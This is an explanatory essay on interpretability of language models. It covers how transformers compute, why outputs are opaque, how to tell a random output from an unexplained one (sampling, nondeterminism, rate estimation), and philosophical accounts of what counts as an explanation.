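# Explaining opaque AI outputs: from unexplained behaviour to causal mechanism

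## Why a fully recorded computation can still be unexplained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Companies build chatbots and software agents on such models, and occasionally these do things that nobody, including their makers, can explain, such as answering an English question in Russian or filling their metaphors with goblins. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such outputs by finding their causes.

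A model's output can be unexplained even when no data about the computation are missing. A model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the input. Anyone who has the weights can run the recipe and record every intermediate number, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Yet in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that nobody can say with any precision why a model picks one word over another, even when it is summarising a financial report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists this lack of understanding among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk.

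### From a prompt to the next token

Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small and fairly old transformer, in a web browser. One of its examples is the prompt "Data visualization empowers", which is short enough to follow all the way through.

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, the units a language model works in: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". For each token it looks up a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. This gives four vectors, one per position, and almost every later step adds to them. The running total at a position is called its residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,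 2021).

The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers. Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of simple units called neurons. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the stream *x*:

x ← x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x ← x + MLP(x)

An attention head moves information between positions. For each pair of positions *i* and *j* it computes a weight A_ij, which sets how much position *i* takes from position *j*, and it then adds the following vector to the stream at *i*:

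W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

Here W_V and W_O are matrices of learned weights. The weight A_ij comes from comparing a "query" vector computed at *i* with a "key" vector computed at *j*. Positions later than *i* get a weight of zero, so the result at *i* doesn't depend on later text. The MLP works on each position separately.

Elhage and colleagues show what attention is for by considering a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's vector. At best it learns which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If the current token is "powers", from the end of "empowers", the model cannot tell what is doing the empowering, or even that the word is "empowers". In the full model, attention heads can move that information from earlier positions to the current one.

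After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary, 50,257 of them for GPT-2. These scores are the logits, *z*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the most probable token would rise to 87%. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Because the draw is random, two runs can produce different outputs without any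 hidden cause. The software appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the process.

### How the weights got their values

Everything specific to data, visualization or English is in the weights, not in this recipe. Training produces the weights in three main stages.

In pretraining, developers feed the model an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next token. The training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller collection of example prompts with desired responses. In reinforcement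 learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, some procedure scores them, and the update makes highly scored responses more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

Nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up following. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei compares them to gardeners, who choose the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. He contrasts this with a video game, where a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Someone puzzled by the line can read the code or ask the programmer, but no programmer chose the value of a model's weight. That value is the sum of a huge number of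 small adjustments, each from a different batch of examples.

### Opacity

A process is opaque to an observer when it has causes and structure that the observer does not know or cannot follow, whether or not chance also plays a part. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined opacity more strictly, with scientific simulations in mind. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if, at a given time, the person does not know every "epistemically relevant" element of it, roughly every step that bears on knowing whether and why the result holds. He calls it *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Humphreys argues that no human can examine and justify every step of a large computation.

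Language models easily meet that standard. For the four tokens of the example prompt, the MLP neurons of the smallest GPT-2 produce 4 × 12 × 3,072 = 147,456 activations. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Today's largest models are thousands of times bigger than this GPT-2.

A full record is hard to interpret as well as long. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would leave its owner with "a mountain of computer tape" and no idea how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. A log of activations has the same problem, and its individual entries are not meaningful units. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices that connect to it without changing the model's behaviour, although the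 recorded numbers would change. A single number in the vector, such as the 412th, therefore has no fixed meaning to look up.

Small models can also be puzzling. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and wrap around, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

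How far research could remove opacity depends on what counts as a relevant element. If every multiplication counts, large models are essentially opaque to humans and will stay that way. But Humphreys allows that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial, and that a simulation's opacity would disappear if someone found an exact formula to replace it. On this reading, a short, true account of the computation at a higher level would be enough to remove the opacity. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. Weinberg's glass of water example suggests one reason to agree, because somebody who checked every multiplication might still not understand the result. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This view seems to fit interpretability research best, since researchers usually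 make one behaviour of one model somewhat less opaque.

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) gives three different reasons why a system can be opaque to people: the owner keeps it secret, the observer lacks the training to read it, or the scale and form of the computation prevent even a trained reader with full access from understanding it.

Secrecy is a matter for law and company policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models. Interpretability research cannot end this secrecy and is limited by it, since researchers need access to a model's weights to inspect its activations. Lack of expertise can be addressed by teaching. In a study with 90 participants, Cho and colleagues found that their tool helped non-experts understand transformers better than a blog post or a video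 did. But learning how transformers compute in general hardly helps a person explain why a particular one answered in Russian. The opacity that remains after disclosure and teaching comes from the scale and form of the computation, and this is the part that interpretability might reduce.

### Three questions in "why did it say that?"

Someone who asks why a model gave an answer may want to know what in the input mattered, which internal steps led to the output, or what in training produced those steps. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods of explanation in a corresponding way, by whether they attribute a model's behaviour to parts of the input, components of the model, or items in the training data.

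In an invented case, a museum uses a language model to answer its email. One morning the model replies to a question about opening hours in rhyming couplets. The staff delete words from the message one at a time and find that "Thursday" is responsible. They then check every message on file and find that the model replies in verse whenever a message contains "Thursday" and in prose otherwise, which explains the verse as far as the input goes.

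How the weekday token leads to verse is still unknown. It might raise the logits of rhyming words directly, or it might activate a representation of a weekly poetry column, which then leads the model to write verse. The second mechanism, unlike the first, implies that the column's title should trigger couplets even when the prompt contains no weekday.

Suppose an engineer then traces the internal route and finds that it does run through the poetry column. The model could have learned that route because pretraining included years of the column, or because a contractor writing sample replies for SFT pasted in a few verses as a joke, and the trace doesn't show which. Conversely, if the supplier retrains the model without the contractor's file and the couplets stop, the file was a cause, but that result alone does not reveal the trigger word or the route.

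Which answer is useful depends on the problem someone wants to fix. A visitor who wants plain prose can avoid the word, but the supplier should find the file before training the next model on it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods for all three questions share their basic techniques, and the museum example supports this. Deleting a word, retraining without a file, and switching off a component inside the model are all perturbations, which remove something to see what changes. Testing a deleted word takes one extra run of the model, whereas testing training examples this way takes vastly more computation because the model must be retrained for each one.

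### From highlighting inputs to reverse engineering

Many of the best-known methods for explaining neural networks deal with the input. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most affected the prediction, which a researcher can find by covering patches with grey squares or by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel. LIME switches parts of a single input on and off and fits a simple linear formula to the results, whose coefficients then serve as importance scores. SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats the parts of the input as players in a team and gives each one a weighted average of what it adds to every possible combination of the others:

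φ_i = weighted average over sets S of [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Each of these methods gives the user a set of scores for parts of the input. The scores can be useful, but they can't show intermediate steps that don't appear in the input. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A representation of Dallas triggers one of Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. Highlighting could pick out "Dallas" and "capital" but not "Texas", because that word isn't in the question.

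Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Chris Olah, who coined the name, began this work at Google and continued it at OpenAI, at first on models that classify images. He and his colleagues found neurons that responded to recognisable things, and could sometimes explain how these neurons worked together. For instance, a car detector drew on wheel detectors that responded below the car. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, extended the approach to transformers. They compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish mechanistic work from earlier work on input attribution by its aim, which is to explain how a model solves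 a whole class of problems rather than why it made one particular decision. Understanding a single car detector, for example, should help explain how a model classifies many pictures.

Mechanistic interpretability developed largely on blogs and forums, separately from the academics who were already studying the internals of language-processing models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that when the two groups met, some of the academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering established methods. The complaint had some merit. Probing, which tests what information a network's activations carry, is older than mechanistic interpretability, and researchers now often count it as part of the field.

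The first results on transformers were also modest. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and said they had had much less success understanding MLP layers. Amodei recalls that his colleagues found some neurons in language models that represented a single word or concept, as in the image models, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. The researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

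## Telling a random output from an unexplained one

A language model's software draws each token at random, so a strange output may just be an unlikely draw. Anyone who examines the model's internals before checking this risks looking for a hidden cause of something that happened by chance. The check takes some care, partly because people use the word "random" for at least three different things.

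### Chance, pattern and unpredictability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes processes from their products. In a chance process, everything that came before leaves the outcome open. The best candidates are quantum processes, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. The outcome alone doesn't show whether chance produced it, because a coin showing heads may have landed that way or someone may have placed it heads up.

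A product, usually a long sequence of outcomes, is random in another sense if it has no pattern. Chance processes can have unsurprising products. For example, a thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly include a head. A researcher can also take a good random sample of incomes without using chance, by choosing everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7, as long as that digit is unrelated to income.

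Defining "pattern" is difficult. Equal frequencies are not enough, because 10101010… has as many ones as zeros. The Champernowne sequence, which strings together the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, passes a much harder test: in the long run, every block of digits turns up as often as any other block of the same length. Yet anyone who knows the rule can work out every digit. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure in the 1960s that catches such cases. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

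K(x) = min { length of p : program p prints x }

A sequence x of *n* bits is patternless if K(x), the length of its shortest description, is about *n*. Most sequences are patternless. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one sequence in 1,000 has a description that saves more than 10 bits. No program can compute K for every sequence. Finding a short description shows that a sequence has a pattern, but a failed search shows very little.

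Unpredictability, unlike chance and pattern, depends on who is predicting. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, argues that randomness is a special case of unpredictability. This definition is close to everyday usage, but it is a poor one for an investigator, because an opaque process is also unpredictable until somebody finds out how it works.

Most of the "random" numbers in computers come from pseudo-random generators, which involve no chance. One called drand48 keeps a number *x* and updates it like this, where "mod" means taking the remainder after division:

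x ← (25214903917 x + 11) mod 2^48

The results look haphazard to anyone who doesn't know the starting value. With it, a few lines of code reproduce them all.

Cryptographers spent a quarter of a century looking at numbers from the drand48 generator without recognising them. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that much of the internet's security software relies on. Each curve came from a "seed" number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, that an NSA employee had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had traced the seeds to drand48, which somebody had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda's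 *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) reproduced the result. For example, the seed of the curve P-256 is the 1,842nd candidate after a start at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so even an agency that could choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, had only about 2^30 options. The most detailed proposal for a backdoor needed roughly 2^70 options. However, the generator produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions.

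Chaotic systems are also deterministic, but their output can be patternless. The rule x ← 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1, roughly doubles any small error at each step, so someone who knows the starting value to ten decimal places can't predict the value beyond about 33 steps. For almost every starting value, a record of whether *x* is above or below ½ is as patternless as a record of coin tosses, because each step in effect reveals another digit of the starting value.

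Neural networks can also store patternless data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures with random labels in place of the correct ones. The networks learned the whole list of labels, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. With ten possible labels, such a list takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, to write down, and the pictures can't be used to shorten it. The trained network is predictable, because it gives a picture the same label every time, and an engineer might be able to trace how it retrieves that label. But it contains no general rule about frogs or trucks, so the explanation of why it labels one picture "frog" ends with the random label that picture was given in training.

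A sampled token depends on both the probabilities the model computes and a random draw. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a number between 0 and 1, usually with a pseudo-random generator. It outputs the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third if it is higher. The weights and the prompt explain why the third token had a 9% chance and not one in a billion. Such an output is both opaque and partly random, and interpretability researchers can explain only the opaque part, which is how the model computed the probabilities.

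### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

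The variation starts with rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which numbers are added. With a limit of three digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 comes to 1230, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1230 + (4 + 4) comes to 1240. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

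Something must also change the order from one request to the next. The popular explanation was concurrency. The chips that run language models have many cores working at the same time, and if the chip adds their results in whatever order they finish, the rounding will vary. In a post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that he had believed this "like many others".

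The concurrency account is wrong because language models rarely add results in the order they arrive. Doing so requires an operation called an atomic add, and the computation that turns a prompt into logits typically contains none. Engineers avoid it by assigning each whole sum to one core, or by splitting the sum into parts and combining these in a fixed order. In a simple test from Thinking Machines, one large matrix multiplication is repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results agree to the last bit even though the chip uses many cores and rounds throughout.

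The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. When there are many requests, each core can do complete sums on its own, but when there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same outputs. The variation is nondeterministic only from the position of the user, who cannot see its cause.

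To test this account, the engineers wrote new versions of the kernels, the small programs that carry out the additions. These "batch-invariant" kernels add in the same order for every batch size. In attention, for example, the engineers fixed the size of the pieces into which the software splits a sum, rather than the number of pieces. All 1,000 completions then matched. This is good evidence for the account, because removing the suspected cause removed the whole effect. The new kernels are slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software.

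Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature 0 they can only change the outcome where two tokens are almost tied for first place. "Queens" and "New York" were presumably such a pair. Each completion then continues from different words, so they drift further apart. If a model at temperature 0 sometimes switches to Russian, rounding may determine when, but it doesn't explain why a Russian token was so close to the top or how the model reached that point.

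Small numerical differences can also change a model's weights during training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the responses and another computes the updates, and the two round differently. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems without correcting for this, the model's reward collapsed partway through. When both programs computed identical values, training ran smoothly.

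### Measuring how often it happens

An investigator with a strange output can begin by trying to reproduce it. This requires the same version of the model, the complete prompt (including any hidden instructions the company adds), the same sampling settings and seed, and if possible batch-invariant numerics. If the output recurs, it is stable enough to study. The investigator then runs the prompt many times with different seeds to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Next, the investigator changes one thing, such as a word in the prompt, and measures the rate again to compare.

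Estimating how often an output occurs requires runs with different seeds. If the seed and the numerics are fixed, 1,000 runs only repeat the same result. The estimate should also exclude the output that prompted the investigation. Someone noticed it because it was strange, perhaps among millions of ordinary ones, so counting it would inflate the rate.

Suppose the behaviour appears in 8 of 1,000 independent runs. The estimate is 0.8%, and a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a range around it:

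[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.008, *n* is the 1,000 runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.4% to 1.6%, so even with a thousand runs, the upper bound is about four times the lower bound.

Now suppose that a change to the prompt raises the count to 30 in 1,000. The two rates differ by 0.022. To see whether luck could account for that, the investigator pools the runs, which gives an average rate *q* of 38 in 2,000, or 0.019, and computes the standard error of the difference:

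√( 2q(1 − q)/n ) ≈ 0.0061

The difference is about 3.6 standard errors. If the change had no effect, a gap this large would appear roughly once in 3,000 such comparisons. With only 100 runs each and counts of 1 and 3, the gap would be about one standard error, which is common by chance. Someone who tries 20 different wordings should expect about one to pass the usual threshold of two standard errors by luck.

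A count of zero doesn't show that a behaviour never happens. If its true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no case in *n* runs is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate a service that answers a million requests a day would produce 3,000 cases daily. An investigator needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. Looking inside the model may help. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods which use a model's internals can estimate the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling. It covers joint work by current and former researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety.

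This arithmetic assumes independent runs. The Feynman completions may well not be independent, since requests in the same batch share a batch size and will tend to produce the same completion. The eight "New York City" completions could all come from one brief period of low traffic on the server, and another afternoon might produce none or fifty. An investigator who can't control the numerics can at least alternate between the two prompts, so that traffic affects both about equally.

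### Can anyone explain a single unlikely draw?

Suppose a model answers an English question in Russian in 8 of 1,000 runs, including run 217. The rate does not explain why it did so in run 217.

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected. If the laws are statistical, the explanation has to make the event highly probable. In his example, penicillin explains John Jones's recovery from a streptococcus infection because almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. By this standard, a Russian answer that had a probability of 0.8% has no explanation.

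Salmon (1971) argues in *Statistical Explanation* that high probability is the wrong requirement for an explanation. It lets in bad explanations, such as crediting vitamin C with curing a cold because nearly everyone who takes it recovers within a week, even though people who don't take it recover just as fast. It also rules out good ones. Paresis is a brain disease that strikes only people with untreated latent syphilis. Doctors explain a case of paresis by pointing to the syphilis, even though only a small percentage of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis.

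According to Salmon, explanation depends on relevance. An explanation divides a broad class of cases into groups with different probabilities and places the event in one of them. The probability of paresis is low among untreated syphilis patients but far higher than among people in general. The division should continue until no further factor makes a difference, and Salmon calls a group that has reached this point homogeneous. Medicine may not have found the next factor for paresis. Physicists can explain the decay of an atom in an alloy of uranium and lead by saying that it was a uranium atom, but there is probably no further factor to find, because according to the best available theory nothing distinguishes the uranium atoms that decay in a given minute from those that don't.

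A low overall rate of an odd output from a language model may combine two groups of messages with very different rates. In the invented museum case, the model replied in verse whenever a message contained "Thursday". If one message in 125 contains the word, the staff will see verse in 0.8% of replies, as they would if each reply had an independent 0.8% chance of being in verse. Once they sort the messages by that word, the rates are 100% for messages that contain it and 0% for the rest. It makes sense to try dividing messages by wording, language, model version or time of day before attributing an output to random sampling.

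An unlikely outcome will probably occur at least once if there are enough trials. The chance of a double six is 1 in 36 on one throw of two dice, but better than even over 25 throws. Salmon accepts this as an explanation of why double sixes occur from time to time, but it doesn't explain why one came up on a particular throw.

Salmon holds that a correct account of the probability is all the explanation there is for a single case. He extends this even to factors that make an event less likely. Suppose someone picks one of two bent pennies at random and tosses it. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the toss comes up heads and the penny was the one that favours tails, naming that penny lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%. Salmon says that it still explains the result, though he admits that many people would deny this. His view does sound odd when applied to a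 language model. If an instruction to answer in English cuts the rate of Russian replies from 5% to 0.8%, the instruction belongs in a full account of the rate, but most people would say that the remaining Russian replies occurred despite it.

Unlike uranium decay, a language model's sampling normally uses a pseudo-random generator. The runs are therefore not homogeneous in Salmon's sense, because the seed completely separates the Russian answers from the English ones. Run 217 was in Russian because the generator returned, say, 0.996 at the first token. That explanation is true but almost useless to the developers, since with another seed the same number would have come up in some other run. They need to know why numbers above 0.992 led to Russian, which means explaining why the model gave Russian the probability it did.

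### Do striking patterns always have reasons?

A stable rate of 0.8% where one would expect almost zero is a pattern, and most researchers would assume that something in the model accounts for it. In two pieces of work, ARC tries to say when that assumption is justified.

One concerns what to expect in the absence of a reason. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit of mathematicians. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default estimate treats them as independent:

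E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number chosen at random below *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below *N*, and infinitely many in total. When they wrote, no one had proved that there are infinitely many.

They distinguish two ways in which such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. The method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, so finding none or two should not be surprising. The second is defeasibility, which means that somebody may later notice a connection the estimate ignored. For example, the same reasoning predicts with 100% probability that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, but one number in every such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. For twin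 primes, the known connections raise the estimate by only about 30%.

Standard errors measure only the first kind of uncertainty. A gap of 3.6 standard errors is strong evidence if the runs are independent, but may mean nothing if all the cases came from one batch. Presuming independence also helps investigators spot connections. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers and slips into Russian in 1%, and the two are independent, both should occur together in one answer out of 10,000. An investigator who finds both in one out of 200 has reason to look for a common cause.

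ARC would like to turn this reasoning into an algorithm, a "heuristic estimator", which takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as never contradicting a proof it has received and ignoring irrelevant arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. Two years later, the follow-up paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) still described the estimator as hypothetical.

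The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations.

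Take a reversible circuit, one that never sends two inputs to the same output, with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs of this kind, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a chance of 2^(−n) of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is

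(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For *n* = 10, this probability is about 1 in 10^445. But some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that a single fast checking program can recognise every such reason. For each circuit with the property, there would be a reasonably short string of advice, growing only polynomially with the size of the circuit, that makes the checker accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice would make it accept. The advice need not be a proof. If a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest, the probability of the coincidence rises from almost zero to about 37%, and the checker has to accept that as a reason even though the circuit may not have the property.

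Neyman's conjecture is unproved, and he suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it. An earlier version failed because a checker could succeed just by trying the circuit on a few inputs, without any reasons, and he acknowledges that the current version may have a similar flaw. Researchers he has talked to disagree about the underlying intuition. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the center's later turn, in 2025, towards the more concrete goal of finding methods that estimate a network's outputs better than random sampling does.

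ARC cares about coincidences because trained networks are an example. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, and Neyman believes that some structure in the weights must account for this. He writes that a refutation of the conjecture might make ARC lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. The principle applies to stable rates, not to individual draws. A single odd reply is not an outrageous coincidence, because a billion replies will include many with a probability of one in a million. The principle also doesn't guarantee a reason that people could understand. ARC's explanations are for computers to check, and Neyman thinks the advice may need to be roughly as long as the description of the circuit.

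## Deciding what would count as an explanation

Two people can agree on every fact about a model's odd behaviour and still disagree about whether they have explained it. Often they are asking different questions or expecting different things from an answer. An investigator who decides early which question to ask and what to expect from an answer will know what to look for and when to stop.

### Why this output rather than that one

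In another invented case, a chess club runs a language model at temperature 0 to answer members' questions. A member pastes in the first five moves of a game and asks, in English, what White should play next. The model replies in Russian. The secretary tries many other short messages and finds that the model replies in Russian whenever a message contains at least five chess moves, and in English otherwise.

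If the secretary wants to know why the reply was in Russian rather than English, the answer is that the message contained enough chess moves. Explaining why it was in Russian rather than German requires a different answer, perhaps that the pretraining text included a Russian chess magazine and no German one. If last month's version of the model answered the same message in English, the secretary may want to know what the developers have changed since.

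Questions like these are contrastive, because they compare what happened with an alternative. For a language model, a contrastive question has the form "Why does it produce A rather than B on inputs like X, when it produces B on inputs like Y?" The more alike X and Y are, the fewer possible causes remain. The five-move and four-move versions of the member's message differ in a single move. "Can I castle out of check?" differs from the original in almost every way, so we would learn very little from comparing them.

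The softmax formula shows how the choice of B changes the answer. For two tokens A and B it gives

p_A / p_B = exp((z_A − z_B) / T)

Only the difference between the two logits matters, so anything in the model that raises both equally cancels out. Suppose one component adds 3 to the logits of both the most likely Russian opening word and the most likely English one, because replies usually open with a word. This component helps explain why the reply doesn't open with a chess move, but not why it is in Russian.

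Let *d* be the Russian word's logit minus the English word's. If these are the two leading candidates, the reply opens in Russian whenever *d* is positive, and the model then continues in the same language. Suppose that for a message with *m* moves

d = 0.5m − 2.2

Four moves give −0.2 and five give 0.3, so the reply switches to Russian at the fifth move.

The question also determines how much detail the answer needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory with a shattering window. The fine physical details of the impact affect exactly how the window shatters, but most of them make no difference to whether it shatters. Similarly, the secretary's question about the language has a far shorter answer than the question of why the model produced that exact Russian sentence.

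### Laws, interventions, mechanisms and levels

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel required that the thing to be explained follow logically from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the derivation cannot do without. For example, Newton's laws, together with the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun, explain where Mars will be next year. The secretary can similarly argue that the model replies in Russian whenever a message contains at least five moves, that this message contained five, and that the reply was therefore in Russian.

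It isn't clear that the secretary's rule is a law, though. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald. The second statement, even if true, doesn't explain why any member is bald. Hempel never managed to define the difference satisfactorily. The secretary's rule could also be a coincidence among the messages the secretary tried.

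The best-known objection to Hempel concerns a flagpole. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length

L = h / tan θ

The height of the pole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the shadow. We can also derive the height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, as h = L tan θ, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height. The secretary's rule also allows us to infer backwards. The Russian reply implies that the message had at least five moves, but the reply isn't the reason the member typed them.

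The philosopher James Woodward asks instead what would change if somebody intervened. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without interfering with Y in any other way, would change Y. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but changing the shadow with a lamp doesn't shorten the pole. The test also separates causes from things that merely accompany them. If members who paste in long games mostly write after midnight, the hour will predict a Russian reply, but sending the same message at noon won't make the reply English.

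The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports two complaints about this approach: that it is hard to say what makes a claim about an unrealised possibility true, and that an explanation should be about what actually happened. The first complaint is weaker for language models, because an engineer can make the change and run the model again. Redundancy causes more trouble in practice. In a message with 20 moves, *d* is 7.8, and deleting any one move only lowers it to 7.3. Someone who tested the moves one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Changing only one thing is also hard, because deleting a move shortens the message. Even with a clean result, the secretary wouldn't know how the moves lead to Russian.

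Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that scientists explain by finding mechanisms, which they defined as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting state to an end state. In the chess club's model, some attention heads might carry information about the moves to the end of the message. An MLP might combine this information into a representation of an annotated game, which raises the logits of Russian words. Other components might respond to the English words in the question and lower those logits. The organisation of these parts matters as much as what each does, because the opposition between the two groups produces a threshold.

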